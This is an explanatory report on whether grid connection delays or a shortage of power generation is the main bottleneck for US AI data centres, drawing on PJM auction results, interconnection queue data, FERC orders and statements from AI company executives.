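# Is Grid Connection or Power Generation the Main Bottleneck for AI Data Centres?

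## How does an AI data centre get its power, and what is the dispute about?

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the chips used to train and run AI models. The largest campuses now draw about one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A gigawatt can meet the needs of 750,000 American homes, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Data centres of every kind used just under 2% of US electricity in 2018 and about 4.4% in 2023. Their share may reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a Harvard study of Virginia and Texas.

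AI companies, utilities and governments broadly agree that electricity limits how fast AI data centres can open, but they disagree about whether the main constraint is grid connection or power generation. Some point to a shortage of high-voltage lines and a slow process for connecting to them. Others point to a shortage of power stations and of the gas turbines that many of them use. If grid connection is the main constraint, a new power station does little for a data centre that can't receive its electricity. If generation is the main constraint, connecting data centres faster only makes the region run short of power sooner.

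### From the power plant to the chip

At a power plant, a generator produces electricity at perhaps 20,000 volts, and a transformer beside it raises the voltage to several hundred thousand to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, and the heat a wire gives off grows with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. High-voltage lines carry the electricity across country to substations, where more transformers lower the voltage again. These lines and substations make up the transmission system. Houses and shops get their electricity through a further network of local wires, but a data-centre campus drawing hundreds of megawatts usually has its own substation, connected directly to the transmission lines.

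Grids store little electricity compared with what they deliver, so a grid operator has to match supply to demand from second to second. PJM, for instance, runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus Washington DC. Its engineers worry most about peak demand, on hot afternoons or freezing mornings when everybody uses power at once. Lines have to be able to carry the load in those few hours a year, according to *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025), a report from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank.

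A new data centre campus needs a grid connection that can carry its peak demand. Interconnection is the process of completing the studies, contracts and equipment upgrades needed for that connection. The utility's engineers simulate the grid with the campus drawing full power, including the case where a nearby line or transformer fails. If the simulation shows an overload, someone has to build a bigger transformer, a new substation or a new line before the campus gets full service. Developers can build a very large data centre in 18 to 24 months, according to the Belfer Center, while a high-voltage transmission upgrade often takes 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and construct.

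The campus also needs enough accredited capacity in its region. Accredited capacity is the output a grid operator expects a plant to be able to supply when the grid is under most strain, and it is less than the plant's rated maximum. A solar farm gets little credit where that strain peaks on a dark January morning. A gas plant gets more, minus a deduction for breakdowns and frozen fuel lines. Operators want total accredited capacity to exceed forecast peak demand by a set amount, called the reserve margin, and a campus that runs around the clock adds nearly its whole draw to that peak.

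Virginia is the centre of the world's data centre industry. The Belfer Center reports that in 2023 the state imported about a third of its electricity from coal, gas and renewable plants in the western part of PJM's territory. A new data centre campus in Virginia therefore relies on both power stations in other states and the transmission lines that carry their electricity, and adding only plants or only lines could still leave it short of power.

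Power plants and data centres apply for grid connections through separate processes. The developer of a power plant or battery joins the generator queue, under rules overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and new plants typically spend four to five years there. A data centre developer files a large-load request, traditionally with the local utility. These requests include many duplicates, because a developer can ask several utilities to power the same campus and then build where it gets the best offer. The Belfer Center calls these "phantom" requests and notes that in some regions the requested load exceeds the utility's entire existing demand.

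Grid connection and power generation are less separate than the paperwork suggests, though. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't reliably serve. Such customers may wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. So when a utility quotes a date seven years away, the cause may be an unbuilt power line or power station. The developer waits just as long either way and will probably call both a grid delay, which accounts for much of the dispute.

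### What it means for a constraint to bind

A binding constraint is the only step that, if eased, would bring a data centre into operation sooner. The example below is invented, including all its numbers.

Suppose a developer starts every step on the same day. The building takes 24 months, the chips 18, the grid connection 60, and new accredited capacity in the region 48. The developer could also skip the grid and build gas turbines on the site, which takes 36 months. Each route takes as long as its slowest step, so the data centre could open after 60 months using the grid or 36 using the turbines. The developer chooses the turbines because they are faster.

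In that case the on-site plant is the bottleneck. The grid connection is the longest step in the example, but halving it would not deliver power any sooner, because the grid route would still take 48 months, compared with 36 for the on-site route.

If the turbine makers have sold out and the on-site route takes 72 months, the developer goes back to the grid and the campus opens after 60 months. Halving the connection time from 60 months to 30 would now save only 12 months, because the campus would still have to wait until month 48 for regional capacity. Halving only the wait for regional capacity would save no time, because the connection would still take 60 months.

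| Invented case | Grid route (months) | On-site route (months) | Campus opens (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Starting case, connection time halved | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Turbines sold out | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Turbines sold out, connection time halved | 48 | 72 | 48 |
| Turbines sold out, regional capacity time halved | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Turbines sold out, both halved | 30 | 72 | 30 |

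A long wait for a connection is therefore weak evidence that connections are holding AI back. To judge that, one also has to know what the developer would have done next and how long that would have taken.

In practice, developers cannot start everything on one day. Most permits have to come before construction, as noted in *Build AI in America* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A campus can also open at partial capacity with some generation on site, or take the interruptible service that Gramlich described, which means opening before the region has enough capacity for the hours when supply is tightest.

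### From chips to power, and partly back

In 2023 the industry complained about a shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Nvidia dominated the supply. Microsoft unveiled its own AI chip that November, and Hetzner (2023), in *Satya Nadella instructed Microsoft to design its own silicon chip*, presented it as a possible end to Nvidia's "stranglehold". In the summer of 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, named both electricity and chips as bottlenecks, according to *Amazon Warns AI Capacity Limits, Stock Retreats*, a summary of his earnings call.

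On a podcast dated 31 October 2025, the host asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether the industry was heading for a glut of computing power. Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power, or "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Without that, he said, a company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He called this his problem today: "I don't have warm shells to plug into." A shell here is an empty data centre building with power and water ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. Nadella added that Microsoft was no longer "chip supply constrained", a remark Notebookcheck also reported.

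A year later, hardware is again among the complaints, this time because of memory, the chips that hold data for the processors. In July 2026 Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy attributed the increase to memory costs, Fortune (2026) reported. In September the memory maker Micron announced that its revenue had almost quadrupled. Wheatley (2026) attributes the growth to AI in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand*.

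However, these complaints are mostly about price. An expensive part doesn't delay a data centre if the buyer pays for it and it arrives, and the biggest buyers are paying. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy said on 29 October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, and that "almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up". High prices are still a sign of scarcity, and smaller buyers may not be getting the parts they need.

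The companies have become vague about what limits the quantity of computing. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts on 28 October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that she also mentioned delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver. That leaves open whether those suppliers lacked chips, buildings or electricity. In July, executives at Alphabet, Google's parent, had described the company as "supply-constrained" and planned to rent outside capacity as a stopgap. When an analyst asked where the constraints were most severe, chief executive Sundar Pichai explained how the company divides its computing among its products, according to AllMind AI's transcript of the call.

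On Microsoft's July call, Nadella said the company had nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use in its largest regions over the preceding year (Microsoft, 2026). Hood added that customers quickly bought the capacity this freed. Faster installation would have gained little if those GPUs had been waiting for a powered building, so the bottleneck at those sites that quarter seems to have been installing the chips. Microsoft also added a gigawatt of capacity that quarter, so the shortage of powered buildings had presumably eased, at least in places.

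Memory is again the main complaint about cost, but none of these autumn remarks identifies either memory or the grid as the main limit on how much computing the companies can bring online.

### What the buyers say limits them

Google has blamed connection most directly. On 14 January 2026 Marsden Hanna, its global head of sustainability and climate policy, called transmission barriers "the number one challenge we're seeing on the grid". He was speaking at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank (Gairola, 2026, *Google Executive Warns US Power Grid Isn't Keeping Up*). Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* reports that waits for a connection had passed a decade in some parts of the country. Hanna was ranking only the problems data centres face "on the grid", and did not compare them with those of a campus that makes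 its own electricity.

OpenAI has stressed generation. In its 2025 submission to the White House, it called for the United States to build 100 GW of generating capacity a year and described electricity as a strategic asset in the race with China, Tom's Hardware reported. The United States had added "several dozen" gigawatts the previous year and China more than 400, according to Anthropic's report.

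In a July 2025 report, Anthropic identified both grid connection and power generation as limits. It estimated that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028, and said that meeting this need will take data centres, power plants and transmission lines together. Training a frontier model concentrates demand in one place, and Anthropic projects that a single training run could need up to 5 GW in 2028. The main difficulty is delivering that much power to a few sites, so the report's proposals for training focus mainly on permits, transmission and interconnection. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, can be spread over many smaller data centres near those users. For inference, the report also proposes faster approval of geothermal, gas and nuclear plants, and loans for manufacturers of turbines and grid equipment. Whether a company sees grid connection or generation as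 the main bottleneck could therefore depend partly on whether it is considering training or inference.

Microsoft and Amazon are harder to place. A missing warm shell could mean an unfinished building, an unfinished substation or a region with no spare capacity. Nadella's phrase "close to power" suggests that the problem was location, which puts him closer to the connection camp, though not firmly in it. Jassy measures his business by its power capacity but doesn't say which part of the system is short. "We're now double the power capacity that AWS was in 2022," he said of Amazon's cloud division on 30 October 2025, as quoted in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. He expected capacity to double again by 2027. Whatever the limit was, the division had still added more than 3.8 GW in the previous twelve months, according to Stratechery's *Amazon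 Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*.

All five companies know their own projects first-hand, so their statements are useful, but several were also asking for something. OpenAI's figure comes from a request to the government. Anthropic's report asks federal agencies to lease land for data centres, use existing powers to avoid lengthy state reviews of new lines and, if national security calls for it, require utilities to make connections. According to Rep. Scott Peters's office, Hanna promoted high-performance conductors, which raise the capacity of the existing grid, as a "no-brainer opportunity" at an event largely about permitting. Nadella was answering a question about a glut, and it is more comfortable for him to attribute idle chips to a lack of power than to a lack of customers.

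Large electricity buyers also have some financial reason to see the grid as the bottleneck, which may influence their view. The Belfer Center notes that utilities often spread the cost of transmission upgrades over all their customers because a stronger network benefits everyone on it. A company that builds its own turbines pays for them itself. However, Virginia has begun to shift more of the transmission costs onto data centres, and Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged in early 2026 to carry a larger share.

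## Does connecting to the grid hold data centres back?

*Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a June article in the magazine Works in Progress, makes the fullest argument that connection is the main constraint. It claims that AI companies are short of electricity because joining the grid takes too long, even though the US has enough power or could soon build it. Private developers already organise and fund 88% of the large power projects in development, and high prices attract more of them. The article attributes these projects' delays to a first-come, first-served queue, studies that engineers have to repeat when an earlier applicant drops out, and upgrades sized for peaks that last a few hours a year.

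Data centres and power plants both wait for grid connections. A data centre's own wait delays it directly, while a power plant's wait delays a data centre only if the region runs short of accredited capacity in the meantime. Most of the good statistics are about power plants.

### How one withdrawal forces new studies

*Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) dates the basic process for connecting a power plant to 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger plants. A developer applies to the grid operator. The operator's engineers simulate peak demand, much as a utility does for a new data centre, and estimate the cost of any grid upgrades needed to connect the plant. The developer then decides whether to go on. Works in Progress reports that almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.

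If the developer stays, the operator works out how to physically connect the plant to the grid and quotes a price for that too. The developer then either withdraws or signs an interconnection agreement, after which the utility starts building the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months.

The simulation has to include the plants ahead in the queue and any upgrades they are due to pay for. If one of those plants withdraws, the results for the plants behind it may be wrong. Suppose a line has room for 500 MW of new generation, and three plants apply in order: a 400 MW solar farm, a 300 MW wind farm and a 350 MW gas plant. The solar farm fits, but the remaining 100 MW is too little for the wind farm, so its developer has to pay $60 million for an upgrade that adds 600 MW. That leaves 400 MW spare, and the gas plant connects without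 needing an upgrade.

Then the solar farm withdraws. The wind farm now fits on the existing line, so its developer no longer has to pay for the upgrade. Only 200 MW is left for the gas plant, whose developer would have to pay the $60 million. If that developer also withdraws, engineers have to restudy any project that depended on the upgrade.

Studying the three plants together makes their bills less volatile. The group needs the upgrade whether or not the solar farm stays, and the plants split the cost by size.

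| Upgrade bill in the invented example ($ million) | Studied in turn, all stay | Studied in turn, solar leaves | Studied together, all stay | Studied together, solar leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, 400 MW | 0 | – | 23 | – |
| Wind farm, 300 MW | 60 | 0 | 17 | 28 |
| Gas plant, 350 MW | 0 | 60 | 20 | 32 |

Actual upgrade costs can change just as sharply. In one case, which Works in Progress calls extreme, a 242 MW wind farm was already running when a restudy roughly tripled its bill for upgrades, from $33.5 million to $99 million. In Order 2023, FERC made cluster studies, which assess projects in groups, the standard for the grid operators it regulates. It also raised deposits and asked developers for proof that they control their land, to discourage speculative applications.

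Clusters don't shorten the wait for construction. A new plant usually can't connect until the utility has finished the upgrades, even if they matter only at peak times. In Texas, ERCOT lets a plant connect earlier if it agrees to shut off when the lines are full, an approach called connect and manage. Works in Progress credits this approach with much of ERCOT's speed and recommends that other operators adopt it. Those operators already offer a similar service, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they apply to connect, because only that service qualifies them for payments for being available when demand is high.

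Connect and manage is a weaker remedy if the region is short of generation. A plant that has to shut off at the peak supplies energy for most of the year and lowers costs, but it adds no accredited capacity, so it does little for a grid that is likely to run short on a January morning.

### The queue for power plants

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, publishes the standard count of the generator queue. Its July 2026 edition put the plants and batteries waiting at the end of 2025 at 2,061 GW, down 10% in a year and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. Most of these projects will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. The median wait in 2025 was well over three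 years for a connection agreement and over five years for commercial operation, though the second figure covers only some regions.

Developers withdraw for many reasons, including trouble with land, permits, finance or finding a buyer, so the 13% does not measure how much generation the queue has blocked.

The queues show signs of improvement. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports that plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Interconnection.fyi sells queue data and is Berkeley Lab's partner on the count. Projects that withdrew had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025, which suggests that developers are learning sooner that a project won't work. More than 22% of queued projects now have an approved agreement, which S&P Global (2026) considers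 an early effect of Order 2023.

The queue's shrinkage is less informative. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) notes that many of the withdrawals in late 2025 were probably a response to changes in tax law. In May 2026 another 43 GW dropped out of the count because PJM had told older applicants to reapply under its new rules and some had not. New applications to PJM later pushed the national total back above 2,000 GW for a time.

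All these figures describe power plants. To link them to data centres, Works in Progress cites PJM, where suppliers paid $14.7 billion for capacity at auction in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. The article estimates that the cost would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had connected. That may be right, but it would mean that the slow queue caused a shortage of generation. The article also reports that PJM could not buy all the capacity it needed in 2025, and that ERCOT forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. These facts are hard to reconcile with its claim that there is no energy shortage. The queue also cannot explain why many plants with signed agreements remain unbuilt.

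### How long data centres themselves wait

PJM (2026) said in September that it has no queue for data centres and other large loads, and relies on local utilities to report them. Those utilities' procedures vary widely. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, a report for a non-profit group of power-system engineers, found that many places rely on ad hoc procedures not designed for facilities of this size (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026). It is also unclear which regulator could impose standard deadlines or penalties for late withdrawal. Without common milestones, utilities' waiting times are hard to compare, so the evidence comes mostly from individual places.

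Northern Virginia offers some of the clearest evidence that connecting to the grid holds data centres back. In July 2022 Dominion Energy, the local utility, began telling data centre companies that power for some new buildings in eastern Loudoun County would arrive years late. The cause was bottlenecks in its transmission system, which Dominion expected to last until it completed new lines in 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Dominion Resumes New Connections, But Loudoun Faces Lengthy Power Constraints* (2022).

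Two years later the company warned that connecting a data centre larger than 100 MW would take up to seven years, one to three years longer than before. Bloomberg's *Data centers face seven year wait for power hookups in Virginia* (2024) reports that the warning came in a letter from Dominion's transmission arm and did not affect projects it had already evaluated. The process had typically taken three to four years, according to Axios (2024).

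The Loudoun delays are better evidence than the seven-year wait, because Dominion said power lines were the problem there. Dominion was dealing with a surge of connection requests in 2024, so the seven-year wait could reflect new construction, a backlog of studies or both.

Some waits were still that long in 2026. *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the wait at up to seven years in some regions. Google has complained of waits of more than a decade. But these are the longest waits, and none of these sources gives a national median for data centres.

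### Is the United States building enough lines?

American companies completed 888 miles of new high-voltage line (345,000 volts or more) in 2024, down from nearly 4,000 in 2013, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025). The group first reported 322 miles for 2024, then corrected the figure after FERC revised its data. A 2024 Department of Energy study implied a need for roughly 5,000 miles a year, so even the corrected figure is less than a fifth of what is needed.

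Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which produced the report with Gramlich's firm, Grid Strategies, is an advocacy group for more transmission. It describes itself as a non-profit coalition of business, labour, consumer and environmental groups and "other transmission supporters", but its announcement doesn't name its funders. Comparing with 2013 also makes the decline look steep, because California, Texas and two other large regions were each building hundreds of miles at the time.

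The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), a draft published in July, gives a less alarming picture of construction. Utilities brought 8,700 to 12,500 circuit-miles into service each year from 2016 to 2023, a pace the department calls steady. Its count is much broader because it includes upgrades, rebuilds and lines down to 69,000 volts. Both sets of figures can be true if utilities have mostly maintained and strengthened local networks and built few long new lines. A campus may need only the local work, but a region that imports its power, as Virginia does, also needs the long lines.

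The draft identifies load growth as the main driver of future transmission needs. It also estimates that congestion, where full lines force operators to use more expensive plants nearby, cost $11 billion in 2023, with most of the cost falling in 5% of hours. This supports the argument that the grid is strained only occasionally. The department reports that the cost fell from $21 billion in 2022, when gas prices and storms pushed it up, while Works in Progress gives a similar figure for 2023 but presents it as a 45% rise. These figures don't show that congestion has been getting steadily worse.

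MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, has now approved $21.8 billion of new transmission. Texas has approved its first 765,000-volt lines as part of a $33 billion plan for the Permian Basin, its main oil region.

### Europe's connection problem

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centres planned worldwide. Waits are also long in Europe. In 2025 Ember, an energy think tank, put the average at seven to ten years in the established hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The extreme case is Ireland, where data centres used more than a fifth of metered electricity in 2024 and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish regulator began allowing new connections again, on the condition that new data centres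 provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Ireland's connection rules therefore address a shortage of generation as well as a shortage of network capacity.

Britain has concentrated on reforming the queue for grid connections. In 2025 its system operator abandoned first-come, first-served and reordered more than 700 GW of projects, giving priority to plants that are ready to build and fit the government's energy plans, which mainly helps generators. For data centres, the government has created AI Growth Zones, which offer easier planning permission and help in securing grid capacity. Moving one data centre up the queue brings it power sooner, but another customer waits longer unless the network's capacity grows.

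### What the reforms can change before 2030

Order 2023 is the furthest along, because most regions adopted it in 2024. It can bring more plants into operation before 2030, particularly those that developers can build quickly once they have an agreement. Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places in a fast-track study group. Several operators already run fast tracks, but officials choose projects by scoring them. The case for an auction is that developers know things officials don't, such as whether neighbours will oppose a project, and would bid accordingly. An auction would give priority to projects that are more likely to be built, but it wouldn't shorten the time utilities need to build each upgrade.

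FERC has only recently begun to address how data centres connect to the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to standardise and speed up connections for loads of 20 MW or more. In December FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for co-location (placing a data centre beside a power plant). A follow-up order in June 2026 set terms for new kinds of transmission service in PJM, including an interim service and a "non-firm" one, which the operator can interrupt. These services could help a campus before 2030 by letting it draw some power while grid upgrades are still unfinished.

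On 18 June 2026 FERC also told the six regional operators it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones within 60 days. The orders cover five categories of reform, including faster studies, protection for other customers' bills and new services for flexible loads. As Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains, the orders did not themselves change any rules. Operators could also ask for a pause of up to 90 days to draft their own plans. Majkut and colleagues compared each operator's existing policies with FERC's five criteria and judged them plausibly sufficient in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect piecemeal change over several years.

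The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, was ahead of the other grid operators. FERC had already approved its dedicated studies for large loads, its quick route for power plants within two substations of the load they serve, and its non-firm service, which a customer can use for up to seven years.

Five operators have now submitted plans, Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. New York's operator had earlier told FERC that it was aiming for around March 2027, according to the law firm Day Pitney. PJM's plan, filed on 16 November, is the most ambitious. PJM would study large loads and power plants together and cut the process from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Applicants would have to prove earlier that they are ready to build, and large loads could take interim service while utilities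 complete the upgrades.

PJM wants a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. A one-year study starting then would end in 2028, leaving less than two years for construction before 2030. So the plan could help campuses that need modest upgrades or can manage on interim service, but probably not those waiting for a major new line.

Some customers expect the combined queue to make delays worse. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that this "mega queue" would slow both new plants and customer connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). The example above suggests one way this could happen. If loads and plants share a study, a data centre that drops out can change the results for the plants, and a plant that drops out can change the results for the data centres. PJM's answer is to screen out weak projects early, so the effect on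 delays depends largely on how well the screening works.

FERC's authority is also limited because states regulate retail electricity service. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that in October 2026 FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for curtailing large loads, partly because it intruded on state powers.

New long-distance lines will take longer than any of this. FERC's 2024 Order 1920 requires regions to plan transmission at least 20 years ahead, but FERC has extended every region's deadline for complying. Some of the filings on lines between regions aren't due until June 2027, according to Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *FERC docket tracker*. The Belfer Center says a major upgrade takes seven to ten years, so a line whose planning starts in 2027 would open between 2034 and 2037.

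Faster permits could shorten the wait. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to speed up reviews for data centres that add more than 100 MW, and for the lines and plants that serve them. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, is intended to shorten environmental reviews and restrict lawsuits against projects. Both deal with federal approvals, which matter most on federal land, but states decide the route of most lines. Before 2030, such measures are more likely to help complete lines that are already well advanced than to get new ones built. Utilities can add capacity sooner by fitting better wires to existing towers, and FERC's June orders direct operators to consider such alternatives.

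## Is there too little generation?

American power plants have a combined rated capacity of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010, and demand barely grew for most of that time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that data centres still don't have power to spare, because much of the new capacity isn't dependable when the grid is under strain.

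Over those years coal plants closed, and much of what replaced them was wind and solar. PJM credits a coal plant with 84% of its rated output, a gas plant with 78% and a nuclear plant with 95%, but an onshore wind farm with 34% and a solar farm with 13%. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that the total, known as accredited capacity, had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. It concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region.

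CSIS acknowledges that this calculation is rough, since each grid operator rates plants differently. The one-for-one rule is also slightly too strict. According to a July presentation by PJM (2026), its forecasts assume that a data centre will use 70% of its final capacity unless there is evidence otherwise, and will take at least three years to get there. A 1,000 MW campus therefore adds about 700 MW to the forecast.

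CSIS also cites the seven-year waits in Northern Virginia as a sign of scarce electricity. The waits are weak evidence for a shortage of power stations, because Dominion blamed power lines for the delays in Loudoun County. PJM's auctions are a more direct test of whether there is a shortage.

### What PJM's auction found

PJM buys accredited capacity before each delivery year, which runs from June to May. It forecasts peak demand and calculates how much capacity would limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. Plant owners and customers willing to cut their use then offer capacity at a price. PJM generally accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all the accepted suppliers in an area the same price per megawatt. Suppliers receive this payment for being available, and plants earn separately for the electricity they sell.

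The July 2026 auction covered the year starting in June 2028. The auction and utilities that arrange their own supply together secured 149,182 MW, 6,831 MW (about 4%) less than PJM required, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day. A plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity would earn about $59 million a year at that price.

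| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Reserve margin secured | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

High prices have so far attracted little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only about 525 MW in the July auction, down from 774 MW in the previous one. Total offers rose by 3,447 MW, mainly because PJM raised its ratings of plants and fewer owners held capacity back. Coal offers fell by about 3,500 MW, mostly because owners plan to close plants. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system fails to bring new capacity online and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

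Missing the target would leave PJM with thinner reserves in 2028, making power cuts more likely, though not certain, during a heatwave or a cluster of plant failures. The risk could become much greater if demand keeps growing. In the worst case modelled in a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, supply falls short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard (reported in DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

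The shortfall also doesn't automatically stop a data centre from opening. If a utility connects the campus anyway, every customer in the region shares the higher price and the added risk. Generation becomes the binding constraint only when a utility refuses or limits service because supply is short. Gramlich noted that utilities generally refuse or limit service to customers they can't serve reliably, but the auction results don't show how many data centres they have turned away.

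Other regions face similar pressure. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, forecast in its 2025 long-term assessment that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over ten years. A year earlier it had forecast a rise of 132 GW. But NERC relies heavily on forecasts from utilities and grid operators, so if they overstate data centre demand, its forecast will be too high.

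### PJM's emergency purchase

PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-off purchase called the reliability backstop. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years, which developers could borrow against much more easily than the one-year payments from the regular auction. PJM would pay an average of at most $555 per MW-day, so buying the full 6,831 MW could cost about $1.4 billion a year.

PJM had planned to start taking bids on 30 September 2026. The day before, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months. The dispute was mainly about who should pay, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026). Under the amended plan that PJM (2026) filed on 29 October, bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May. PJM would divide the cost according to each area's growth in large loads between summer 2026 and 2028/29.

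That schedule leaves a winning project about a year to be ready for June 2028. A developer starting from scratch could hardly build a large gas plant in that time, so the purchase will probably mainly help projects already under way or add supply after 2028.

### When new plants could arrive

Building a gas plant can take as little as a year, but the developer needs a turbine first. CSIS reported in 2025 that the three main manufacturers, GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi, had order books stretching past 2028. A project ordering equipment then was unlikely to run before 2030. Gas plants are also expensive. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of eight large ones, with 3.8 GW of reliable output between them, at around $10 billion (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*), or roughly $2,600 per kilowatt.

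The backlog limits how fast construction can accelerate, but many American projects in it will still open this decade. CSIS cited government data showing nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, and a broader survey that put the possible total above 70 GW. American developers built more than 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, though manufacturers would have to expand to repeat that.

Technology companies have also signed nuclear deals, most of which will deliver little power before 2030. The earliest large addition was to come from Microsoft's agreement with Constellation, a nuclear operator, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. CSIS expected it to supply 835 MW from 2028. The largest AI campuses each draw more than that. Google and Amazon have invested in smaller reactor designs. The first few are due around 2030, but CSIS doesn't expect small reactors to add significantly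 to national supply until the mid-2030s.

### Is demand overstated?

Duplicate and speculative requests can push large-load totals to implausible levels. By late 2025 ERCOT was tracking more than 200 GW of large-load requests, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever served.

In 2025 Ohio approved rules under which new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a utility in PJM's territory, must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the 17 GW of lost requests may have moved to other states, but the drop suggests that more than half of the power originally requested was not firmly tied to Ohio.

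Forecasts are more selective than lists of requests, but they may still be too high. Grid Strategies' *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* estimates that American utilities' forecasts overstate data centre demand by roughly 25 GW. Maryland's consumer advocate complained that utilities in PJM apply widely varying standards when deciding which projects to include (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2025).

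PJM has since tightened its rules so that only projects with a firm commitment, such as a signed service or construction agreement, count towards the capacity auction. Partly as a result, PJM cut its forecast of the summer 2028 peak by 4.4 GW in January 2026. The new forecast also reduced the shortfall in the previous auction, for 2027/28, from about 6.5 GW to 2.6 GW, Utility Dive reported.

The July auction already used the lower forecast and still fell 6.8 GW short, but utilities then lowered their large-load forecasts again. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW through the backstop. PJM won't set the final amount until April 2027. If it is that low, lower forecasts will have removed over 90% of the July shortfall without any new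 power stations.

This is the best evidence against an immediate generation shortage, but there are two reasons for caution. A utility may lower its forecast because a campus is delayed, perhaps waiting for a substation, rather than cancelled. Slow grid connections would then be hiding a generation shortage that appears once the campus connects. PJM's short-term forecasts have also sometimes been too low. Its zone-by-zone figures for July 2025 add up to about 8.2 GW of actual data centre demand, against a forecast of 7.7 GW (PJM (2026)).

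In January, however, PJM raised its longer-term forecast for growth in summer peak demand from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which would add about 66 GW by 2036. That averages more than 6 GW a year, over ten times the new capacity that the July auction secured. Forecasts that far ahead include projects without firm commitments, so they are much less certain.

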